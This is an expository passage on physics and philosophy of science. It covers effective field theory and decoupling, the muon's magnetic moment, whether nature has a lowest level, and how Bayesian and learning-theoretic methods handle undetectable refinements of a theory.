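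According to *Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory*, the theorem holds only if the full theory is renormalizable, meaning that a limited number of measured constants can absorb all the infinities in its calculations. The theory must also have no spontaneous symmetry breaking, the process that gives many known particles their mass, and no particles whose left-handed and right-handed forms interact differently. The Standard Model, the current theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, violates the last two conditions.

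A heavy particle can have large effects at low energies if all its mass comes from symmetry breaking. A greater mass then requires a stronger interaction, and *TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) explains that the extra strength can cancel the usual suppression of a heavy particle's effects. The top quark, for example, changes the relative strength of two kinds of weak interaction by nearly 1 per cent, and this change grows with the square of its mass. In the early 1990s, physicists estimated that mass from precise measurements of the Z boson, a lighter particle. Experimenters at Fermilab discovered the top quark in 1995, and its mass agreed with the estimate.

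### Fermi's theory of weak decay

In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of radioactive beta decay in which four particles interact at a single point. Physicists later applied the same idea to the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, which decays into an electron and two neutrinos. They now know that the muon first turns into a neutrino by emitting a W boson, which almost immediately produces the other two particles.

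If g is the strength of the W boson's interactions and q is the energy and momentum it carries, the quantity that determines the decay rate is proportional to

g²/(M² − q²) = (g²/M²)(1 + q²/M² + …).

Fermi's theory is the first term, with g²/M² as a single measured constant. The W boson's mass, M, is about 80.4 GeV, while q cannot exceed the muon's mass of about 0.105 GeV. The next term is therefore at most (0.105/80.4)², or 1.7 parts in a million, of the first. Averaged over the ways the energy can divide among the three decay products, it changes the decay rate by about one part in a million.

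That is roughly the precision of the best measurement of the muon's lifetime, which the MuLan experiment in Switzerland published in 2011. But even a perfect measurement would not have revealed the W boson, because physicists use the lifetime to calculate Fermi's constant, and the extra term would only have changed their result slightly. They could detect the term only by comparing the lifetime with another measurement, such as one at a different energy.

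Low-energy experiments also could not determine the W boson's mass, because Fermi's constant fixes only the ratio of the boson's coupling strength, g, to its mass, M. A boson of 80.4 GeV with a g of 0.65 would give the same constant as one of 8.04 GeV with a g of 0.065. Physicists had to revise Fermi's theory in the late 1950s, after they found that the weak interaction distinguishes left from right. But the revised theory still had four particles meeting at a point, and it remained accurate for decades without including a W boson.

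The theory's own predictions showed that it was incomplete. It predicts that neutrinos and electrons interact more often at higher energies, and at several hundred GeV the calculated probabilities exceed one, so the theory had to fail before that point. The correction from the W boson is about 1 per cent when q is 8 GeV, and it becomes large as q approaches 80 GeV. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produced W bosons in 1983. For anyone who studies only muon decay, the boson is still a refinement with almost no practical consequences.

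### How coarse-graining removes information

Decoupling is about heavy particles, but detail can also disappear when observers look only at large distances or long times. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) uses Fisher information to measure how quickly this happens. Fisher information indicates how precisely a given amount of data can determine a model's parameters.

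In one model, particles start at the same point on a line and hop at random. At each step, a particle stays where it is or moves up to three places in either direction, so the model has seven parameters, one for each possible move. After one step, an observer can measure all seven equally well by recording where the particles are. After many steps, she can still measure how fast the number of particles is growing, how fast they drift and how widely they spread, but the finer features of the hopping rule become harder and harder to recover.

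For example, suppose particles move along a line by one of two rules. Under the first, a particle moves one place left or right at each step, with equal probability. Under the second, it stays put with probability 3/4 and moves two places left or right with probability 1/8 each. After one step, observing a single particle is enough to tell the rules apart. After 1,000 steps, both rules give almost the same bell-shaped distribution, with the same average and spread. An observer would need about ten million particles to detect the remaining difference with reasonable confidence.

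Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 13-parameter model of a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. As they recorded fewer of its sites, only two combinations of parameters stayed easy to measure: the distance from that temperature and the strength of the applied magnetic field. In models from other sciences, they found that some combinations would take around ten billion times as much data to measure as the easiest one. People can use such models successfully without knowing these values, because the values have so little effect on observations.

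In the hopping example, the information about the rule becomes very small but never reaches zero, whereas the hidden numerals in the coin-like system would leave no trace in even an infinite record of letters. Someone with enough particles, or a way to observe a single step, could recover the hopping rule. But these calculations also assume that someone has already thought of the model and only needs to find its parameters.

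### Carroll's argument about everyday life

If heavy particles have almost no effect at low energies, then undiscovered ones cannot easily upset predictions at those energies. The physicist Sean Carroll argues on this basis in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists have good reason to think they know all the laws underlying everyday life. He calls these laws the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He claims only that the Core Theory is accurate over a range of energies and interaction strengths that includes all of biology, chemistry and ordinary technology, not that it is final.

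An unknown particle can matter to people only if it affects the particles in their bodies and surroundings. For example, it might bounce off an electron. Crossing symmetry, a principle of quantum field theory, relates this process to one in which an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, annihilate and produce the new particle and its own antiparticle. Colliders should therefore make the particle if the interaction is strong enough to matter and the particle is light enough. Between 1989 and 2000, the LEP collider at CERN reached collision energies of up to 209 GeV, enough to make pairs of particles with masses of up to about 100 GeV each.

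A heavier particle could still affect everyday matter indirectly, but such effects typically shrink with the square of the ratio of the energy involved to the particle's mass (expressed as energy). Chemical reactions involve around 1 electronvolt per molecule, so for a particle of 100 GeV this factor is (1 eV/100 GeV)², or 10⁻²².

A very light particle could instead carry a new long-range force. Physicists at the University of Washington reported in 2020 that any such force as strong as gravity must have a range of less than about 0.04 millimetres. Gravity is itself very weak between everyday objects, and two people a metre apart attract each other with a force roughly equal to the weight of a grain of sand. The limits are looser at shorter distances, but gravity between objects of that size is so weak that a force many times stronger would still have little effect.

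The argument therefore allows for new particles and forces that are too heavy, too weak, too rare or too short-lived to matter. Dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together, could consist of such particles. Physicists can find particles that hardly affect anyone, as they did when they detected neutrinos in the 1950s. Tens of billions of neutrinos from the Sun pass through each square centimetre of a person's skin every second, with almost no effect.

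### Testing the assumptions

Carroll's argument assumes that everyday matter obeys quantum field theory. Weinberg gives a reason to expect this. He thinks any quantum theory will very likely look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it agrees with special relativity at those energies and distant experiments do not affect each other's results. This includes theories that are very different from quantum field theory at high energies, such as string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings.

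Most of the direct evidence for the Core Theory comes from particle collisions and fairly simple arrangements of atoms. Nobody has used the theory to calculate the behaviour of a living brain and compared the result with a real one. No collider could detect a law that applied only when 10²⁶ particles formed a brain. Such a law would not be local, because an electron's behaviour would depend on the arrangement of countless distant particles in ways the known forces don't explain. Physicists have no evidence for such a law, but it is excluded from the argument by assumption.

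The argument also assumes that experimenters would have noticed any new particles their colliders made, but many particles would leave no track in a detector. One check uses the Z boson, which decays faster if there are more kinds of particle for it to decay into. The LEP experiments found 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of light neutrino, which agrees well with the three already known. A fourth kind with the usual interactions would have raised this number unless its mass exceeded about 45 GeV. A particle with much weaker interactions could have gone unnoticed, but it would also have less influence on everyday matter.

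Even a very small effect can matter if nothing else produces the same result. The Sun shines because protons fuse into heavier nuclei, and in the first step one proton has to turn into a neutron. Only the weak interaction can do this. The W boson, which carries this interaction, has a rest energy tens of millions of times the typical energy of a particle in the Sun's core, so the process is extremely slow, but life on Earth depends on it. A description of the Sun that left out the weak interaction because its effects are so small could not explain why the Sun shines.

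An undiscovered interaction might similarly allow something that known physics forbids. For example, many proposed theories predict that protons eventually decay. The Super-Kamiokande experiment in Japan has monitored a huge tank of water for such decays and found that the average proton lifetime is more than 10³⁴ years for the most commonly predicted kind. A human body contains about 2 × 10²⁸ protons, so this kind of decay would destroy at most about one every 500,000 years, which is too few to affect anyone's health. The general claim requires a similar check for each kind of process that known physics forbids.

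A further worry comes from the Higgs boson's mass, one of the constants in an effective theory that should grow with M instead of shrinking. If much heavier particles exist, a typical theory would give the Higgs boson a mass close to theirs, unless large contributions happened to cancel. The measured mass is about 125 GeV, and physicists have found no new particles that explain why it is so low. Some physicists suspect that the usual reasoning about separate energy scales is incomplete. Carroll's argument can survive this problem because it uses the measured mass without needing to explain it, but it relies on the same general framework.

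Experiments can test an effective theory over a range of energies, but not at future dates. Carroll gives strong reasons to doubt that an unknown particle is influencing our bodies now, but he does not solve Hume's problem of induction. His argument also has no bearing on idle refinements, such as Kosoy's example of suffering people beneath the quantum fields, because these need not affect any experiment.

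### The muon's magnetism

The muon offers a sensitive way to look for undiscovered particles. It acts like a tiny magnet, and a number called g relates the magnet's strength to the muon's spin. In Paul Dirac's 1928 theory, g is exactly 2 for a particle like the muon. Other particles that briefly appear around the muon raise g by about 0.1 per cent. Physicists report the difference as a = (g − 2)/2.

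Every kind of particle that interacts with the muon contributes to a, including undiscovered ones. In most theories, a new particle of mass M contributes an amount proportional to m²/M², where m is the muon's mass. This is the same suppression as in Fermi's theory. The electron's magnetism is easier to measure precisely, but the muon is about 207 times as heavy and therefore about 43,000 times as sensitive to new particles.

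An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found that a was larger than theorists predicted. The gap grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as the calculations improved. A team at Fermilab then repeated the measurement more precisely. They sent muons around a ring in a magnetic field, where each muon's spin direction turns slightly faster than its direction of travel. The difference between the two rates gives a.

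The team announced its final result in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025). *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis. The average of the Fermilab and Brookhaven measurements is 0.001165920715, with an uncertainty of 124 parts per billion. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) updated the prediction to 0.00116592033, with an uncertainty of 530 parts per billion. The two values differ by about 0.6 of their combined uncertainty, so the search has found no sign of a new particle.

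The discrepancy disappeared because the prediction changed, while the measurement stayed almost the same. The current average is more than five standard deviations above the theorists' 2020 prediction of 0.00116591810. The difficult part of the calculation is the contribution from quarks and the particles that bind them. The theorists worked it out from measurements of electron–positron collisions in 2020, but calculated it on a space-time grid in 2025. The collision experiments disagree with one another, and most of them also disagree with the grid calculations. Aguillard and colleagues say physicists need to resolve these disagreements before they can make a firm comparison with the Standard Model.

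Heavy particles could also exist without spoiling the agreement. A new particle of mass M with an interaction strength of about 1 would change a by roughly m²/(16π²M²). For a mass of 1,000 GeV, this is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, or roughly a ninth of the uncertainty in the prediction. Better calculations would make the test more sensitive, since the measurement is already 4.3 times as precise as the prediction. But the effect shrinks with the square of the mass, so a particle ten times as heavy, with the same interactions, would change a by only about 1/900 of the prediction's present uncertainty.

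### Whether there is a lowest level

These experiments show how a finer level could remain hidden, but not whether there is always another level to find. David Bohm argued in *Causality and Chance in Modern Physics* (1957) that scientists should not assume there is a last level. Every law they had tested thoroughly had turned out to hold only under limited conditions. They could never test a claim that a law holds without limit, because experiments are limited in range and accuracy. Bohm also thought the assumption was harmful because it discouraged people from looking further, particularly for hidden variables beneath quantum theory.

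This part of Bohm's case is close to the refinement argument. But he also proposed that nature has what he called qualitative infinity, an unlimited depth of properties that no theory will exhaust. Our inability to prove that a law is final does not support this stronger claim, because a possible refinement need not be an actual one. In a passage that Schaffer (2003) quotes in *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, Bohm says only that his view "is consistent with an infinity of levels".

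In 1993, Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber used effective field theory to support a similar picture. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, describes their view as a never-ending tower of theories. Each theory covers its own range of energies and has its own basic objects and laws, largely independent of the theories above and below it. The physicist Howard Georgi also suggested that the layers might never end. Castellani points out that others draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Weinberg and many other particle physicists accept that current theories are effective but expect to find a final theory underneath.

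Decoupling supports Cao and Schweber less than it may seem to. The theorem describes what happens if a heavy particle exists, but gives no reason to think one does. Its proof also starts from a renormalizable full theory, and some renormalizable theories might hold at all energies. In the theory of quarks, for example, the force weakens at shorter distances, and physicists can extend the calculations to arbitrarily short distances without a breakdown like the one in Fermi's theory. A tower could end with a theory like this.

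The levels of the tower are also not fully independent. Fermi's constant once looked fundamental, but physicists can now calculate it from the W boson's mass and interaction strength. Gravity may also limit how far down the tower goes. Examining a distance of about 10⁻³⁵ metres would require concentrating so much energy in one place that, according to general relativity, it would form a black hole. If shorter distances have no physical meaning, the tower cannot continue downward in the usual way, although some other kind of refinement might exist.

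The philosopher Karen Crowther, in *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), adds that many of the reasons for expecting unknown physics come from problems within quantum field theory that a better formulation of the theory might remove. She thinks physicists should remain undecided about what lies beyond their current theories, and that they may well replace the present tower of theories.

Jonathan Schaffer also recommends suspending judgement. He breaks the case for a lowest level into three claims: that physics will one day be complete, that the complete theory will describe particles, and that those particles will have no parts. He argues that no evidence supports any of them. Scientists have a poor record of predicting the end of physics. Albert Michelson thought in 1894 that most of the main principles were probably in place, and Max Born expected in 1928 that physics would be over in six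 months. In 1979 Stephen Hawking expected theorists to finish their work before 2000, with a theory that physicists have since abandoned.

Weinberg argued that physicists' deepest principles have become simpler and that chains of explanation seem to converge on a common source. Schaffer asks why those chains must reach the source in a finite number of steps. A sequence can converge without reaching its limit, as the fractions 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approach 1.

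He also uses an idea of Blaise Pascal's to separate the question of whether physics can have a complete theory from the question of whether the world has a lowest level. Pascal imagined that every bit of matter contains a miniature universe, whose matter contains smaller universes, and so on forever. If the same laws applied in all of them, physicists could have a complete theory of a world with no lowest level. An endless hierarchy of metapixels made of metapixels would be similar, because one short rule would describe every layer. An observer could then have a final account of the rules, although she could never certify that they applied to all the layers.

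### Replies to Schaffer

The philosopher Craig Callender disagreed when Schaffer first presented his argument. *Why Be a Fundamentalist* (2001) argues that an infinite hierarchy cannot do what Schaffer wants it to do, and that we should not remain neutral between such a hierarchy and a lowest level. Defenders of a lowest level can also appeal to simplicity, since an infinite series of undiscovered levels adds a great deal to a theory that works without them. Schaffer replies that endless levels also have an advantage, because every object's behaviour would then have an explanation in terms of its parts. Both considerations concern how plausible the hypotheses are before anyone looks at the evidence, so they may justify favouring one hypothesis but cannot establish that it is true.

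Another reply is that an endless series is impossible, or at least that nobody has shown it to be possible. If everything depends on something deeper, it may seem that nothing could exist. O'Conaill and Pearson (2023) claim only that we currently lack reasons to believe a world without a fundamental level is possible, and they ask their opponents to provide some. Schaffer had offered two in 2003, noting that mathematicians have consistent models in which everything has smaller parts, and that some serious physical theories treat matter as infinitely divisible. Critics can answer that a consistent model of parts does not show that such a world could exist.

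Schaffer later believed that something must be fundamental. In a 2010 paper, he argued that the whole universe is fundamental and that its parts depend on it. This view is compatible with matter being divisible without end. So even if everything must ultimately depend on something fundamental, it does not follow that there are smallest particles or that physicists have found them.

### What past discoveries suggest

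Physicists have repeatedly found smaller parts inside things they once considered basic. Atoms turned out to contain nuclei, nuclei to contain protons and neutrons, and protons and neutrons to contain quarks. Schaffer asks whether we shouldn't expect this pattern to continue.

Until physicists reached the bottom, a world with a lowest level would produce the same kind of history of discoveries as a world without one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the levels never end and that, if they do end, each level has a 50 per cent chance of being the last. After four levels have been discovered, she should think there is about an 89 per cent chance that the levels never end and about a 6 per cent chance that the fourth is the last. If she had started with a 1 per cent chance that the levels never end, the chances would be about 7 and 46 per cent respectively. The four discoveries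 affect her views in both cases, but her starting assumptions matter much more.

Physicists have also looked for parts inside quarks and found none. In 2016 the ZEUS collaboration in Hamburg reported that a quark's radius is less than 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, about one two-thousandth of a proton's. This is some evidence that quarks have no parts, but a hydrogen atom is more than 60,000 times as wide as the proton inside it. If quarks are smaller than protons by a similar factor, this search did not reach scales small enough to detect their structure.

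The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even though the evidence they had supported those alternatives equally well. Later scientists thought of the alternatives and accepted them. For example, nobody in the eighteenth century considered general relativity as a rival to Newton's theory of gravity, although it would have fitted the observations of the time. Stanford's most detailed cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He concludes that many current theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has thought of yet.

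This is a stronger reason for doubt than the contrived variable h, because Stanford's alternatives are theories that scientists eventually came to believe. It also weakens any argument by elimination of known rivals, because an observer can divide her confidence among all the theories she knows and still leave out the correct one.

Ludwig Fahrbach objected in 2011 that most of this history comes from periods when there was very little science. He estimated that about 80 per cent of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and the best-supported theories have been largely stable since then. Stanford has replied that modern science may also be more conservative, because researchers depend on grants and peer review and have less freedom to pursue radical ideas. Neither the growth of science nor its conservatism is easy to measure. More scientists can test a theory more thoroughly, but if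 they share the same assumptions, they may all miss the same alternative.

Other critics point out that new theories often preserve much of the old ones. General relativity gives nearly the same planetary orbits as Newton's theory, and physicists still use Fermi's theory for muon decay. Stanford can answer that scientists usually learn which parts of a theory were worth keeping only after they have found its replacement. Newton's followers were as confident about absolute space and time as about the orbits. Effective field theory helps somewhat, because it lets physicists say in advance where they expect the current theory to remain accurate. It can give them reason to trust a prediction about muon decay, but not the belief that four particles really meet at a point.

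## How confident an agent may become

An observer who cannot certify that her description is final may still think it very probably is. Her residual credence is the probability she assigns, after considering all her evidence, to the existence of a hidden refinement. More evidence can bring this probability close to zero for some kinds of refinement, but has no effect on it for others.

### How evidence changes the odds

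By Bayes' rule, observing a record r multiplies the odds of a refinement D′ against the original description D by the likelihood ratio, P(r | D′) / P(r | D). The odds therefore rise if the record is more probable under D′ and fall if it is more probable under D.

Suppose D is the claim that a coin is fair, and D′ is the claim that it copies the result from a million tosses earlier with probability 0.9. During the first million tosses, both give every result the same probability, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the observer's odds do not change. D′ is an out-of-range refinement until the next toss, when it becomes a predictive one. From then on, each toss that matches the earlier one multiplies the odds in favour of D′ by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.2. If the coin does have this memory, the observer will typically need about 38 such tosses to go from even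 odds to a million to one in favour of D′, or about 75 if she began at a million to one against it. If the coin is fair, she will typically need about 27 to go from even odds to a million to one against D′.

Weaker effects take longer to find. If the coin matched the earlier toss with probability 0.51 instead of 0.9, moving from even odds to a million to one would take about 70,000 tosses.

For an idle refinement, the ratio is 1 for every possible record, so the odds between D and D′ never change. Evidence against other descriptions can still raise the observer's probability for D′, but it raises the probability for D by the same factor.

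### The keypad after a million presses

The keypad that may or may not be a lock shows how much the starting probabilities can matter. The tester has typed a sequence containing every 20-digit code and has seen only zeros. Suppose that before typing she gave probability 1/2 to there being no lock, divided the other half among the possible code lengths, and treated all codes of the same length as equally likely.

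She could have divided it in many ways. She could have given length n a probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which is 1/4 for one digit, 1/8 for two and 1/16 for three. Or she could have used 1/(2n(n + 1)), which is 1/4, 1/12 and 1/24 for the same lengths. Both series add up to 1/2 and give shorter codes a higher probability, and neither looks unreasonable.

The test rules out every lock with a code of 20 digits or fewer. It also rules out any longer code that occurred in the sequence, which includes about half of the 21-digit codes, a quarter of the 22-digit codes and an eighth of the 23-digit codes. A lock with a longer code of n digits therefore goes undetected with probability of about 1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻²⁰⁾.

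The first prior gives locks of more than 20 digits a total probability of 2⁻²¹. The test removes a third of this, because 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. About 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ is left, compared with 1/2 for "no lock". Dividing 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ by the sum of the two gives a residual credence of about 6.4 in ten million.

With the second prior, locks of more than 20 digits have a total probability of 1/42, or about 0.0238, because 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1) and nearly all the terms in the sum cancel. The test removes about 0.0010 and leaves 0.0228. Dividing by 0.5228 gives a residual credence of about 4.4 per cent.

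| Codes the test covers | Presses | Residual credence, first prior | Residual credence, second prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20 digits | 1.05 million | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4% |
| up to 21 digits | 2.10 million | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2% |
| up to 40 digits | 1.1 trillion | 6.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.3% |

The credences of two testers with the same record could therefore differ by a factor of almost 70,000, because their priors give different probabilities to the locks that the test leaves possible. Doubling the length of the test covers codes only one digit longer, which halves the first tester's credence and hardly changes the second's. To bring their credence below 1 per cent, the second tester would have to cover every 98-digit code, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion presses per second.

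Even the second tester should not expect a surprise soon. She gives a 4.4 per cent probability to there being a lock, but only about two in a billion to the next press opening it. This follows from a general limit. The probability she gives at the start to any run of zeros cannot fall below 1/2, because "no lock" alone contributes that much. The probabilities she gives to a 1 at each press, added up over an endless run of zeros, therefore cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. She can forecast the presses very well and still seriously doubt that her description is final.

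### Why certainty requires a prior of 1

If D′ fits the record, so that P(r | D′) is above zero, Bayes' rule leaves D′ with a nonzero probability unless its prior was zero. The tester can therefore become certain that there is no lock only if she gave zero prior probability to every lock that could pass her test.

That would leave her unable to update her probabilities if the keypad output a 1 on a later press. Every hypothesis she considered possible would give this record a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. To avoid this, the statistician Dennis Lindley recommended giving probabilities of 0 and 1 only to logical falsehoods and logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly concludes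 that every possible hypothesis, however unlikely, needs a prior above zero, because no evidence could raise a prior of zero.

The same rule applies to the claim that a description is final, and common statistical methods break it. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a naturalist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She treats each raven as an independent draw from an infinite population and spreads her probability evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens. After seeing n ravens, all black, she gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) to the next k being black. After a thousand black ravens, she is 99.9 per cent sure that the next one will be black, but gives a probability of only 0.1 per cent to the next million all being black. She gives zero probability to all ravens being black, because an even spread gives zero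 probability to any exact proportion, including 100 per cent.

Hutter proposes setting aside some probability for that exact value. Suppose the agent gives 1/2 to all ravens being black and spreads the rest evenly over the other proportions. A record of n black ravens is certain if all ravens are black, and has an average probability of 1/(n + 1) otherwise. The agent's odds on "all black" are then n + 1 to 1, a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.9 per cent after a thousand ravens.

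This rapid progress depends on the rivals she considered. Each of them implied that a raven of another colour would probably turn up before long, so every black raven was evidence against them. If she also considered the hypothesis that the thousand-and-first raven she sees will be the first that isn't black, the thousand black ravens before it would be no evidence against that hypothesis.

### Simplicity and Solomonoff's prior

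Most people would give that last hypothesis a very low prior because it is contrived. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff formalized this preference for simplicity as a single prior for all prediction problems. In Hutter's version, a hypothesis ν has a prior of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾, where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The variable h in the recipe for D′ requires extra code to specify the untested condition and the other rule. If that code takes 30 bits, D′ starts with about a billionth of D's prior.

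Such a prior still leaves considerable room for hidden refinements, because there are so many of them. A typical 30-digit code takes about 30 bits to specify, so each 30-digit lock has a tiny prior. But there are 2³⁰ of these locks, so the two factors cancel, and their combined prior depends mainly on how many bits it takes to specify the number 30. By Hutter's formulas, all the n-digit locks together have a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, where K(n), the number of bits needed to specify n, is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n. Ignoring constant factors, the total for all codes longer than N digits then falls no faster than 1/log₂ N. If it fell exactly that fast, the tester would have to go from 20-digit codes to 400-digit ones to halve it. For large N, a preference for simple programs therefore leaves more credence in codes longer than N digits than either prior in the table does.

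Such a prior also assigns more probability to exceptions under conditions that are easy to describe. After a long run of sunrises, Hutter's predictor gives a higher probability to the Sun failing to rise on day 2²⁰ than on a typical day with a similar number, because a shorter program can specify that day. He admits that this looks odd, but notes that people had good reason to expect software to fail on 1 January 2000.

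Simplicity also depends on the programming language. If a change of language can raise or lower K by up to 100 bits, it might raise K by 100 for one hypothesis and lower it by 100 for another, so the odds between them could change by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Evidence eventually overcomes this factor if the hypotheses predict different observations. For an out-of-range refinement, the whole factor remains until someone tests the condition where the refinement would make a difference. Hutter accepts that predictions from short records can be arbitrary, and suggests making them less so by including all our scientific knowledge in the record. This helps only if that knowledge bears on the refinement.

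Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly either, because no program can compute K. Its defenders reply that programs can approximate it, and that the predictions from different languages converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because predictions from computable approximations are not guaranteed to converge. It concludes that the method does not provide a universal prior for scientific inference.

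Solomonoff's method doesn't help with idle refinements, because Hutter identifies a hypothesis with the probabilities it assigns to observations. D and an idle D′ therefore count as one hypothesis. An agent who cares whether suffering people exist beneath the quantum fields would have to split that hypothesis in two and choose the probability of each part herself.

### Theories nobody has thought of

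So far, the observer has had a list of the possible refinements, even if the list was endless. But Stanford's cases from the history of science suggest that the true theory may be one nobody has thought of. Hutter points out that his class of hypotheses includes every theory a program can express, whether or not anyone has named it. The mathematical class does include them all, but a scientist can only compare theories she can write down.

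In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed adding a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. He thought scientists should not give it a numerical probability. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops this idea into open-minded Bayesianism.

Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20 per cent if it does not. All five tests are positive. This has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen takes precautions and 0.00032 if it does not. If she first thought the two equally likely, she should now be 99.99997 per cent sure that the kitchen is careless.

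Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she treats all three hypotheses as equally probable beforehand, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Her probability for a careless kitchen falls to about 0.03 per cent, although she has made no new observations.

She might try to guard against such surprises by including the catch-all from the start. Let τ be its prior and x the probability it gives to five positive tests. Before she thinks of the strips, her probability for a careless kitchen is

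(1 − τ) × 0.5 × 0.00032 / [(1 − τ) × 0.5 × (0.00032 + 10⁻¹⁰) + τx].

With τ at 1 per cent, this is about 3 per cent if x is 0.5, and 99.99 per cent if x is one in a million. She has no basis for choosing a value of x. The catch-all contains every assignment of probabilities to the test results that no theory on her list covers. Some of these make five positives certain, and others make them almost impossible. To get a single value for x, she would have to average over them, giving a weight to each theory that nobody has yet formulated.

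For this reason, Wenmackers and Romeijn assign no values to τ and x. The unknown quantities cancel when the inspector compares two theories on her list, so she can still say that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. She can also give ordinary probabilities if she supposes that one of the listed theories is true. When someone proposes a new theory, she gives it some of the catch-all's probability and keeps the ratios among the old theories the same.

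The philosopher John Earman worried that if each new theory took its probability from the catch-all, which covers theories not yet thought of, less and less would remain for later theories, until a new one had no real chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that a catch-all with no definite probability cannot be used up. But then an agent no longer has a definite probability that a theory is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this, and say that their approach tells people only what to believe under a supposition they need not be committed to. An agent who follows it can compare her description with the refinements she has thought of, but she has no definite credence for those she has not.

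Wenmackers and Romeijn's approach has a further problem, because it counts data that the inventor of a new theory has already seen as evidence for that theory. Suppose a fair coin has produced a particular sequence of 100 results. Someone then proposes that the coin had to produce exactly that sequence, followed by heads forever. This theory gives the record a probability of 1, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a fair coin, so it becomes more probable than the fair-coin hypothesis unless its prior is extremely small. Once a tail refutes it, someone can propose another of the same kind. Ordinary Bayesian methods guarantee that an observer's forecasts will converge on those of the true hypothesis if it is on her list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's approach loses this guarantee because of such theories.

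The paper's repair gives a new theory no credit for old data. It assigns those data the same probability under the new theory as the observer had given them. This stops the endless series of fitted theories, but it also denies good theories credit for explaining known facts. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and they rightly counted it in Einstein's favour when general relativity explained the difference. Under the repaired rule, that explanation would not have counted, and he would have had to rely on new observations. The food inspector would likewise have to test another dish, or a clean strip, before she could blame the strips.

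### Methods that converge on the truth

Formal learning theory avoids these difficulties by not using prior probabilities. It studies which methods are guaranteed to reach the truth, whatever the observations are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory*, the field began with work by Hilary Putnam in 1963 and E. Mark Gold in 1967. Kevin Kelly and others later applied it to scientific method.

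The claim that a description has no further effects has the same logical form as the claim that every digit in a sequence is zero. One new effect would refute it, but no finite record can verify it. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) explains this using limit points. A possible history is a limit point of a claim if the observations in that history never rule the claim out. The history in which no new effect ever appears is a limit point of "a new effect will appear", because at every stage the effect could still come next. A claim is refutable if and only if it is true in all of its limit points. "A new effect will appear" is false in that history, so no finite record can refute it or verify its opposite.

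They also report that if each observation has only finitely many possible results, and an observer rules out no sequence of them in advance, then every claim she is guaranteed to settle one way or the other has a deadline. This is a stage she can name before she begins, by which she will know the answer. "The keypad will output no 1 in its first million presses" has a deadline, but "the keypad will never output a 1" does not. To get a deadline for the second claim, the tester has to assume one, for example by assuming a maximum number of states.

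Genin and Kelly prove that, with random data, a claim is verifiable in their statistical sense exactly when, for any probability distribution that satisfies it, all sufficiently similar distributions also satisfy it. An observer who cannot verify that an effect is absent can therefore often verify that it is small, for example that it changes a probability by less than 0.01, provided that later samples come from the same source.

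As with the sequence of zeros, an observer can still converge on the right answer by conjecturing, until another effect appears, that there are no more. But she won't know when she has reached it because, as William James said, "no bell tolls" when she has found the truth. Someone who refuses to go beyond her evidence will never make a mistake, but if there are no further effects, she will never reach the right answer either.

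An agent that aims to converge on the truth has a reason to prefer D to its contrived rivals, even if it doesn't assume that simple theories are more probable. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. "All emeralds are grue" is an out-of-range refinement of "all emeralds are green", with the date as the untested condition. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are all grue for some unknown date. Someone who conjectures "green" until she sees a blue emerald will reach the truth in every case. Someone who always expects the next emerald to be blue will never reach the truth if all emeralds are green.

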